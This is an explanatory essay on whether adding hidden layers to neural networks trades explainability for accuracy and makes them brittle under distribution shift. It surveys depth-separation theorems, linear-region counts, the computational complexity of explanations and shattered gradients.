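# Do more hidden layers trade explainability for accuracy, and does that make neural networks fail on new data?

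## The claim and the terms it depends on

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through a series of arithmetic stages. The stages between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called a deep network. Training adjusts the numbers in the arithmetic until the outputs match the labels in a large set of examples.

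People often argue that adding hidden layers makes a neural network more accurate on its training data but harder to explain, and that a network nobody can explain is more likely to fail when the data change. Camburu (2020) sets out most of this argument in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, writing that depth is a key factor in the success of neural networks but comes "at the cost of explainability", and that networks that look very accurate can rely on accidental correlations in their data. Camburu treats such failures as a reason to want explanations. In the popular argument, the lack of an explanation is also a cause of the failures.

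### Three links that can come apart

The argument combines three claims: more hidden layers make a network more accurate, they make it less explainable, and this loss of explainability leads it to fail on new data. Any one of these claims could be true without the other two.

If only the accuracy link holds, extra layers sort images better, in steps that a researcher can follow, and failures on new data do not depend on whether anyone followed them. If only the explainability link holds, extra layers add computation for people to untangle without improving accuracy. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 56-layer network that made more errors on its own training images than a 20-layer one. If only the brittleness link holds, opacity makes models fragile, but the opacity may come from something other than extra layers, such as thousands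 of obscure input variables in a model with no hidden layers.

The claimed link between low explainability and brittleness can also be read in two ways. On the causal reading, a model fails because people do not understand it. On the weaker reading, the model would have failed anyway, but people who understood it could have seen the failure coming. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) take the weaker view in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, where they say that interpretability makes failures easier to detect and fix but does not itself make a model more reliable.

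In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models learned to classify strings of parentheses from examples that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or that the brackets nest properly. Both rules give perfect accuracy on data like the training data, but they give different answers on new strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but doesn't nest. Each rule fits in a sentence, so a model that follows the wrong one is fully explainable but still misclassifies such strings. More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that two models with identical behaviour may contain very different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

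### Layers, depth and width

The standard formula for a layer is

h(i) = f(W(i)h(i−1) + b(i)).

Here h(0) is the input, written as a list of numbers, and h(i) is the list that layer i outputs. W(i) is a table of weights, b(i) is a list of offsets, and f is a function that acts on each number separately. A common choice of f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters.

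Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of two units, W(1) has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both offsets are zero. For the input (3, 1), the first unit computes 3 − 1 = 2 and the second computes −3 + 1 = −2. Applying f to these values gives (2, 0). The output layer adds these two numbers and subtracts 1, without applying f, so the output is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The input (1, 3) gives (0, 2) in the hidden layer and also an output of 1, while the input (2, 2) gives an output of −1.

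The output is positive exactly when the two inputs differ by more than 1. No model without a hidden layer can match this. Such a model computes a weighted sum plus an offset, so its value at (2, 2) is always the average of its values at (3, 1) and (1, 3). If it is positive at those two points, it must also be positive at (2, 2), where the inputs are equal. Without the function f, the two layers together would also compute just a single weighted sum.

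Depth is the number of layers that a signal passes through from input to output, and width is the number of units in a layer. The network above has depth two, width two and nine parameters. Layer counts are not always comparable, however. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, one layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position.

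Most very deep networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input x to what the layer computes, F(x), so that the next layer receives F(x) + x. Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned that a deeper network should never do worse in training than a shallower one, since the extra layers could copy their input, but ordinary training failed to find that solution. With a residual connection, copying only requires F(x) to be zero, which is much easier to learn. Barez and colleagues write the signal at any point in a transformer as the original input plus everything the earlier layers have added. Some information can therefore bypass most of the layers, so the layer count describes only the longest of many routes through the network.

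Researchers often look inside such a network with linear probes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare these to thermometers placed at many points. A probe is a separate classifier that takes the output h(k) of one layer and computes softmax(Wh(k) + b), where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the network. Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network for classifying photographs. The probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 94 percent after the first residual block to 31 percent after the last.

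Later layers hold information about the image in a more convenient form, but they don't hold more of it, because each layer works only from what the previous one passed on. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe reads. Establishing that requires a further experiment, altering the activations and observing the output.

### Accuracy on training, familiar and shifted data

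Suppose a network correctly labels 100 percent of its training images (its training accuracy), 92 percent of unseen images from the same source (its accuracy on familiar data), and 70 percent of images from a different source (its accuracy on shifted data). The eight-point drop from training to familiar data reflects overfitting, which means the network has learned details of the training images that do not recur elsewhere. The 22-point drop from familiar to shifted data is brittleness. A network that scored 72 percent on familiar data and 70 percent on shifted data would be no more useful at the new source, but it would hardly be brittle. The usual argument concerns training accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, whereas most benchmark scores measure accuracy on familiar data.

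Data can shift in several ways. In what statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In symbols, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, where X is the input and Y the label. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

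Alternatively, the class frequencies may change while each class looks the same as before. This is label shift, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines as a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) preserved. It can lower overall accuracy even if the model's accuracy on each class stays the same. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of healthy chest scans and 80 percent of scans with pneumonia, its overall accuracy is 93.5 percent where one patient in ten has pneumonia and 87.5 percent where half do.

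A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Its failure differs from the other kinds because it depends on what the model has learned as well as on how the data have changed. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), the training images contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test images contain every combination of shape and colour equally often. A network that used colour to identify the shape would be right every time in training but only a third of the time in the test, while one that used the shape itself would be as accurate in the test as in training.

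In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned location. So even a three-layer network that has learned a simple rule can fail completely on shifted data. The type of layer also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The demonstration used only one network, so it doesn't show whether a deeper one would have done better or worse.

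Real cases tend to mix these shifts. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. At a new hospital, the images, the disease rate and the usefulness of the token change together. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds inputs that an attacker chooses to cause errors, though robustness to attack is separate from robustness to a new hospital.

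### Four senses of explainability

Explainability is how far people can establish why a model gave its output. This definition is broad, and Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a claim about interpretability means little until its author defines the term. At least four senses of explainability matter here.

In the strictest sense, a model is explainable if a person can carry out its computation by hand in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. The two-unit network above easily meets this standard. ResNet, the family of residual networks for image classification, does not. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) estimate that classifying one image takes about ten billion operations, which would take a person over 300 years at one operation per second.

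A less demanding sense of explainability requires only an explanation of a single decision. Usually a separate method produces this explanation after training, which makes it post-hoc. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. Lipton warns that a saliency map is also local, so moving one pixel may produce a very different map. People are explainable in roughly this sense, because they give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can find those reasons by examining their neurons.

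Another question is whether single units have recognisable meanings. A unit might respond strongly to the word "blue" and to nothing else, and changing its value might push the output towards or away from blue things. Many units instead respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, so researchers often look for meaning in combinations of units.

Finally, people may understand the whole mechanism well enough to explain how the network generally arrives at its outputs and predict what it will do in new situations. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, aims for this kind of understanding. According to Barez and colleagues, its explanations are often still incomplete, because finding one pathway that contributes to a behaviour does not rule out others. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a printout of every operation and parameter describes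 a network completely, but people cannot understand that description.

A model with fewer layers is not necessarily more explainable in all of these senses. A linear model with 10,000 features has no hidden layer and computes one weighted sum, but working through it by hand takes nearly 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication. The two-unit network needs only six multiplications and can be fully described in one sentence. Lipton concludes that sufficiently large linear models can be less transparent than compact neural networks. A linear model's individual weights can also be misleading, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

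Zhang and colleagues disagree. They count a high-dimensional linear model as interpretable if its inputs are, just as they count the source code of Linux, which no developer could hold in mind at once. The dispute is mostly about which sense of "interpretable" to use. For explaining a single decision, the linear model has an advantage because each feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its value, so anyone can list the largest contributions. The comparison is also uneven, since one model has 10,000 inputs and the other has two. It shows only that layer count alone doesn't determine explainability.

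Some theorists instead measure explainability by how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model's decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the trade-off between accuracy and explainability drawn in a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

### Why depth is hard to isolate

Testing any of the links requires changing depth and nothing else, which is close to impossible. Adding layers usually adds parameters. In the residual networks that He and colleagues trained on small images, the 20-layer version had 0.27 million parameters, the 110-layer version 1.7 million and the 1,202-layer version 19.4 million. If the 110-layer network is more accurate or harder to explain than the 20-layer one, the cause may be its greater depth or its sixfold increase in parameters.

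The obvious remedy is to hold the number of parameters fixed, but then adding layers means making them narrower. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. Quadrupling the depth therefore means roughly halving the width. Widening a network also normally adds weights, so *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) widens networks while keeping the number of weights constant.

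Results at a fixed or nearly fixed size can therefore point in opposite directions. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer language model consistently beat a wider 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters predicted text worse than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The second comparison is not quite matched, because the shallower model is about 7 percent larger. The two findings need not conflict, since adding layers while making them narrower may well help up to some depth and hurt beyond it.

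The clearest evidence that depth itself helps comes from comparisons in which the deeper network is smaller. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) reports an experiment in which networks had to decide whether a point lies inside a ball. A three-layer network with about 10,000 parameters did better than a two-layer network with about 80,000. Parameter count cannot explain that result, although the task was already expected to favour depth on theoretical grounds.

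Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tried to limit the harm from narrowing layers to make room for more of them. They built families of language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they offset the extra layers by narrowing only the feed-forward part and left the attention step unchanged. Performance still began to suffer once the feed-forward part became narrower than its input, so a decline among the deepest models may be an effect of narrowness. The deeper models also generally did better on familiar data, which could by itself have improved their results on shifted data. Because this problem affects any test of brittleness, Petty and colleagues also compared models at points in training when their losses on familiar data were equal.

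## What has been proved about added layers

Experiments can rarely change depth without changing something else, but mathematicians can fix the number of units, vary the number of layers, and prove exactly what each arrangement can compute. They have used this approach to study how depth relates to both accuracy and explainability. However, their results mostly concern the best or worst network of a given shape, and a trained network may resemble neither.

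### How layers multiply

Write relu for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let

T(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 1/2).

As x rises from 0 to 1/2, the second term stays at zero and T(x) rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 1/2, the second term lowers T(x) faster than the first raises it, so T(x) falls back to 0 at x = 1. The graph is a tent with two straight pieces, and a network with one hidden layer of two units computes T(x).

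Applying T to its own output gives a function with four straight pieces and peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the inner T rises from 0 to 1, so the outer T traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the inner T falls back to 0, and the outer T traces a second tent. Each further application of T doubles the number of pieces and adds one hidden layer of two units, so applying T k times gives 2^k pieces with 2k hidden units.

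A network with one hidden layer needs far more units to produce the same graph. With a single input, each hidden unit computes relu(wx + b), which bends at one point. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so it can bend only where one of them bends, and m units give at most m + 1 pieces. Matching 2^k pieces therefore takes at least 2^k − 1 units. For k = 10, the shallow network needs 1,023 hidden units, while the deep one needs 20 across ten layers. Counting every weight and offset, the shallow network has 3,070 parameters and the deep one has 61.

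*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) proves the general rule behind this example. Adding a function with *a* pieces to one with *b* pieces gives at most *a* + *b* pieces, but feeding one into the other can give *a* × *b*. Extra layers can therefore multiply the number of pieces, whereas extra units in a layer only add to it.

A shallow network that cannot match the deep one exactly could still come close. To rule this out, Telgarsky took 2^k evenly spaced points and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. For k = 10, the ten-layer network classifies all 1,024 points correctly, because its output is 0 at every even-numbered point and 1 at every odd-numbered one. A function with few pieces cannot cross the threshold between the labels often enough, so it gives the same answer for long runs of points whose labels alternate. A network with 100 units in one hidden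 layer has at most 101 pieces, and Telgarsky's bound implies that it mislabels at least 20 percent of the points.

In this example the deep network is also easier to explain than the shallow one. It performs the same step ten times, doubling its input and subtracting the result from 2 if it exceeds 1. Anyone reading the shallow network's weights would have to find the same pattern among 1,023 separate bends. So extra layers can improve both capacity and explainability when each layer repeats a simple step.

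### How far the depth theorem reaches

Telgarsky (2016) proved the full theorem in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, some relu network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no relu network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average distance of 1/64. The theorem sets similar limits for shallow convolutional networks and for boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees.

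The depths it compares are very far apart. At k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and the shallow ones have up to 20 layers and about a million units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a tighter version, in which the deep network has on the order of L² layers and the shallow ones have L. Even this version doesn't show that 40 layers can do better than 20. Other proofs compare networks with very few layers, such as Eldan and Shamir's result that three layers can beat two when there are many inputs.

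Similar theorems exist for logical circuits, which combine true-or-false values through simple gates. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) observes that shallow circuits cannot imitate certain deeper ones without growing exponentially. (Some researchers now use circuit depth to measure how opaque a language model's reasoning could be.) The parallel with neural networks isn't exact, though. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) states that Telgarsky's construction relies on continuous inputs, and that nobody has proved the corresponding separation for circuits of threshold gates, which receive only zeros and ones.

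The theorem concerns network size, since a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function. It also relies on a target function that few practical tasks resemble. The function with 1,024 pieces has slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, so moving the input by less than a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1.

Proving the same thing for gentler functions is difficult. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers "benign" functions, roughly those without such violent swings. A proof that some benign function is out of reach for networks of six or more layers would also prove new limits on threshold circuits. The natural-proofs barrier, a well-known obstacle, suggests that the usual methods cannot prove such limits. The lack of such a proof for benign functions is therefore weak evidence about whether greater depth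 helps with ordinary functions.

Telgarsky also proved that depth does not let a network fit just any data, although it lets networks represent certain regular patterns with few parameters. Given enough randomly labelled points, every network of a given shape will almost certainly mislabel at least a quarter of them. The number of points required grows roughly with the number of parameters times the square of the number of layers. For example, a network with about k³ layers can reproduce an alternating pattern over 2^(k³) points, but networks of that shape fail on most random labellings of about k⁹ points.

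Training may not find a function even when a deep network can represent it. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard training algorithms fail to learn functions like Telgarsky's, which provide the clearest mathematical case for depth, even when the network is deep enough to compute them exactly.

### What typical networks compute

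With more than one input, the straight pieces become regions of the input space. Within each region the network computes a single weighted sum plus an offset, so researchers call them linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes how the maximum number of these regions can grow exponentially as layers are added. A network with one input and N units could have as many as 2^N pieces, but it has only one if all its weights are zero.

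Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that when an ordinary network's weights and offsets are random, as they are before training, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units. Stacking the same units in more layers does not make the growth exponential.

The reason lies in how a unit creates a bend, which it does wherever the weighted sum of its inputs, plus its offset, crosses zero. For the number of pieces to grow exponentially, these sums must cross zero many times in later layers. That requires very steep or very carefully coordinated weights, and random weights are rarely either. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and offsets of Telgarsky's network, most of the structure disappeared, leaving far fewer pieces.

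Training had little effect on the number of pieces along a line. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before it, to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on test images. Over 20 passes through the data, the number of pieces dipped slightly and then recovered, staying close to the number of units.

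A second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended the result to whole regions. It showed that, at any depth, the average number of regions is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. On a two-dimensional slice through the input space, N units produce about N²/2 regions, so 60 units give about 1,800, whether in one layer or in three layers of 20. The count stayed near this level even in networks that had to memorise random labels, a task on which extra regions should help. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), adds that in some of these experiments the shallow networks had slightly more regions than the deep ones.

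These results undercut a popular explanation of why depth works, which is that deep networks divide their inputs into exponentially many regions. Depth could still be useful, because two functions with the same number of pieces can differ greatly in how well they fit a task. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites work that proposes replacing the exact count with a more robust measure. The theorem does not cover networks that reuse weights in several places, as convolutional networks do, and the experiments used small networks. The number of regions also does not determine how a network performs on unseen examples, although a separate proof shows that, for some networks, test error first falls and then rises with depth.

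### The cost of answering a question about a decision

The main mathematical evidence on the link between added layers and explainability comes from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They measured explainability by how much computation it takes to answer a precise question about one decision. Every feature and every output in their setting is either 0 or 1.

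The answer to the minimum-change question is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. If a journal's automated system rejects a paper, a better motivation and two fewer formulas might have been enough to get it accepted. The answer to the minimum-sufficient-reason question is the smallest set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For the rejected paper, that might be its length and font size, if the system rejects every paper over ten pages in type smaller than 11 points.

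Barceló and colleagues asked these questions, and two related ones, about three classes of model. Linear models have no hidden layer. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that never test the same feature twice on one path. Multilayer networks have one or more hidden layers of ReLU units.

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
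|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the minimum sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a 1? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

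A method runs in "polynomial time" if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. For coNP-complete problems, the quick check works only for a counterexample, which here is a way of filling in the other features that changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder, because just checking a proposed solution may take too long. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder than the others in the table.

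Questions about explanations are never easier to answer for multilayer networks than for linear models or decision trees, and most are harder. This is a formal version of the common belief that simple models are more explainable than neural networks. Which of the two simple models is easier to explain depends on the question. A minimum sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model and hard to find even for a decision tree, whereas counting is easy for the tree and hard for the linear model.

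### What one hidden layer changes

A small example shows why linear models are easy to explain. A model with weights (4, 2, 1) and bias −3 outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus the bias is at least zero. For the input (1, 1, 0), the total is 4 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 3, so the output is 1.

A feature's importance is its weight if the feature is 1, and minus its weight if the feature is 0. The importances here are 4, 2 and −1. Flipping a feature lowers the total by its importance, whatever happens to the other features, so flipping the most important features first reverses the decision in the fewest flips. Flipping the first feature lowers the total from 3 to −1 and reverses the decision, so the minimum change is one feature. With a bias of −1, the total would start at 5, and the first two features would have to be flipped to bring it below zero.

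The same ranking also works for the other question. If the first feature stays at 1, the total cannot fall below 4 − 3 = 1, even when the other two are 0, so the first feature is a sufficient reason by itself. With a thousand features, a computer would only have to sort a thousand numbers.

A single hidden layer is enough to make this method fail. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units computes relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) − 1/2 and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the result is 1/2 when they differ and −1/2 when they are equal, so the network computes exclusive or (XOR).

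At the input (1, 1) the output is 0. Flipping either x₁ or x₂ changes the output to 1, but flipping both gives (0, 0), where the output is 0 again. If each flip contributed a fixed amount, and either one alone were enough to change the output, then both together would change it too. No fixed importance can therefore describe either feature. For example, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1.

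The difficulty grows with more features. Suppose a network has four inputs and outputs 1 only if x₁ differs from x₂ and x₃ differs from x₄. This still needs only one hidden layer of four units. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), all four features have the same role, so any sensible ranking gives them equal scores. Yet flipping the first and third features changes the output from 0 to 1, while flipping the first and second leaves it at 0. A method therefore has to examine combinations of features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100.

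Barceló and colleagues proved that no method can quickly find the minimum change, the fewest inputs that must change to alter the output, for every network unless every NP-complete problem also has a quick solution. Their proof uses vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. In one version, guards stand at junctions joined by corridors, and the goal is to find the smallest number of guards that leaves no corridor without a guard at one end. A network can encode any such map, with one input per junction and an output of 1 when every corridor has a guard. Starting from an input of all zeros, the minimum change is the smallest number of guards. A method that always found the minimum change quickly would therefore also solve every vertex cover problem quickly.

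### Six layers against 36

The encoding needs only one hidden layer, which also explains why shallow and deep networks fall in the same complexity classes here. For a corridor between junctions u and v, a hidden unit can compute relu(1 − u − v), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise, and the output unit then checks that these values add up to zero. The minimum-change question is therefore NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, and remains so for networks with a hundred. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. On this measure, the big increase in difficulty comes with the earliest hidden layers, and adding more does not move the question into a harder class.

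They used parameterised complexity to look for a finer difference. It separates the size of a problem from another number that is usually small, in this case k, the number of features one may change. Vertex cover can be solved in about 2^k × n steps, where n is the size of the map. For k = 10 and n = 1,000 that is about a million steps, which is easy for a computer. Another NP-complete problem is to decide whether a network of acquaintances contains k people who all know one another. In every known method for this, the number of steps has k in the exponent of n. Checking every group of ten among 1,000 people would mean more than 10²³ checks.

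Theorists sort the harder problems of this kind into levels. Barceló and colleagues used a version in which each level corresponds to a type of circuit made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The basic problem at level t is to decide whether switching on exactly k inputs can make a circuit output 1, when no path through the circuit contains more than t gates with many inputs. This closely resembles the minimum-change question, because choosing k features to flip is like choosing k inputs to switch on, and a network with more layers can simulate a circuit with more levels.

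Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change question is at least as hard as every problem at level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. When t = 1, the question for six-layer networks is at level 10 or below. When t = 11, the question for 36-layer networks is at least as hard as every problem at level 11. If level 11 really contains harder problems than level 10, the question is harder for 36 layers than for six. These counts include the output layer, so the networks have 35 and five hidden layers.

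This is the most direct mathematical support for the claim that depth reduces explainability, but it is narrow. The argument cannot separate six layers from 20, because its upper and lower bounds are too far apart. The next pairs it does separate are nine layers from 45 and 12 from 54. It covers only the minimum-change question, and only networks whose weights have few digits. The number of digits can be at most on the order of the logarithm of the number of units. The argument also assumes that each level of the ladder is strictly harder than the one below, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

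The result also concerns the worst case. It implies that questions about the hardest 36-layer networks are harder to answer than questions about any six-layer network, but it implies nothing about a typical 36-layer network. If a 36-layer network passes its values unchanged through 30 of its layers, questions about it are no harder to answer than questions about a six-layer network. Trained networks could lie anywhere between these extremes. Hanin and Rolnick found that trained networks have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum, which is a reason to doubt that they are the worst case here either, though region counts and minimum changes are different things. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human understanding.

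Later work has qualified the result more than disputed it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) confirms that hidden layers make several questions about single decisions strictly harder. But for the global questions it studied, which ask about a model's behaviour over all inputs, a linear model was in the same complexity class as a multilayer network. On this evidence, linear models lose their formal advantage when the aim is to explain the whole model.

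Models without hidden layers can also be hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) and its longer successor, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), apply parameterised complexity to decision trees, rule lists and groups of such models that vote. When many decision trees decide by majority vote, several explanation questions probably have no quick method of the vertex-cover kind, even if every tree is small. Combining many simple judgements seems to be enough to cause the difficulty.

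*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that the difficulty of explaining a model also depends on the range of inputs the explanation has to cover. Its example is a shallow decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Finding a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0", and from which no pixel can be dropped, takes polynomial time. But the guarantee has to hold however the remaining pixels are filled in, even if the result is an image of another digit or a cat. Restricting the guarantee to genuine images of 0 and 1 requires a second model that recognises such images, and the task then becomes NP-hard for the same tree.

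### Shattered gradients

Many explanations of single decisions start from the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. A saliency map built this way marks the pixels whose slight changes affect the output most, and it is most useful when similar inputs have similar gradients. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that similar inputs do not have similar gradients in deep plain networks with random weights.

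One experiment computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks that take a single number as input and have 200 relu units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, so its values at neighbouring inputs were similar. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove this by counting paths through the network. The gradient at an input is a sum over all the paths that pass only through active units, which are units with output above zero. Each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random and independent, the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. They assumed that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both inputs of a pair, so half the units that are active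 for the first input are also active for the second. Of the paths through L layers that are active for the first input, a fraction 1/2^L are therefore active for the second, and the correlation equals this fraction. It is about 0.001 for ten layers and below 0.0000001 for 24.

Residual connections slow this decay because part of the signal skips each layer unchanged. With residual connections alone, the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still shrinks exponentially. The decay slows much more when the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, and a factor β that shrinks what each layer adds. The correlation then falls only about as fast as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, the predicted correlation is 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1. A plain network of the same depth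 has a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on real photographs. To test whether shattering makes training harder, they built a plain network that starts out computing a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere and so isn't shattered. They then trained networks of up to 198 layers on small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary plain networks got steadily worse with depth, and the deepest did worse than a linear model. The networks that started out linear performed about as well as a residual network. Extra layers can therefore reduce accuracy by making a network hard to train, which may partly explain why Kaiming He's 56-layer plain network made more training errors than the 20-layer one.

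A saliency map meant to explain a prediction may reflect noise. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from VGG-16, a trained image classifier with 16 layers and no residual connections. When VGG-16 processed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so two nearly identical frames with nearly the same score could receive quite different explanations.

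Several methods reduce the problem. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a blank image, to the real one. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how much the score drops, so it needs no gradients. Shattering is thus a weakness of raw gradients as explanations, and other methods may still explain the network.

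The formula 1/2^L describes a network before training and probably doesn't hold afterwards, because the path count requires independent random weights and training adjusts all the weights together. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, and they called its effect on training an important open problem. The VGG-16 example indicates that unstable gradients can persist after training, but it covers one network and doesn't compare depths.

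The formula applies to pairs of inputs that share only a quarter of the active units, but two neighbouring video frames probably share far more. If 99 percent of the units active for one frame are also active for the next, the same path count gives a correlation of 0.99^L, or about 0.79 after 24 layers. For inputs this similar, even a deep plain network with random weights would have fairly stable gradients.

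### Difficulty of explanation and shifted data

None of these proofs shows that hard-to-explain networks do worse on shifted data. Telgarsky's theorem compares functions over a single set of inputs. The complexity results concern the model alone and don't involve the correct answers, which are needed to define accuracy.

Small models show that being easy to explain does not determine whether a model fails on new data. Suppose that in the linear model with weights (4, 2, 1), the first feature records whether a chest X-ray shows a hospital's metal token, and an output of 1 means pneumonia. The model is very easy to explain, and its explanation is that the token alone guarantees a diagnosis of pneumonia. At a hospital that puts the same token on every scan, it would diagnose every patient with pneumonia. The XOR network has no such simple ranking of features, but it loses no accuracy on data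 from a new source if the right answer there is still XOR. If the right answer there is x₁ instead, the network is wrong on half of the four possible inputs, although its explanation is exactly as hard to compute as before.

Hanin and Rolnick's result most closely related to brittleness concerns the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region. Two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different labels, so this distance roughly indicates how much an attacker would need to change an input to change its label. On average, the distance is inversely proportional to the number of units, N, and in the networks they trained on digits it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training. The distance therefore depends more on the number of units than on the number of layers, and the result applies to attacks rather than to shifted data.

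The minimum-change question is related to robustness, and some earlier researchers called it "robustness". In this sense, a model whose decision reverses when one feature changes is more fragile than one that needs 20 changes. But the number of changes is separate from the difficulty of finding that number. For some inputs, the token model has a minimum change of one, which anyone can find in seconds. Another network might need 20 changes, and a computer might take years to establish that 19 are not enough.

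## What happens to accuracy on familiar data as layers are added

Some deep networks can compute functions that a shallow network could match only if it were far larger. In practice, though, an added layer helps only if the network learns to use it. Researchers have tested this by training networks of different depths and by removing layers from trained networks.

### The degradation problem

In experiments by He and colleagues, a 56-layer network without residual connections did worse than a 20-layer one on both its training images and new images, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The researchers called this the degradation problem.

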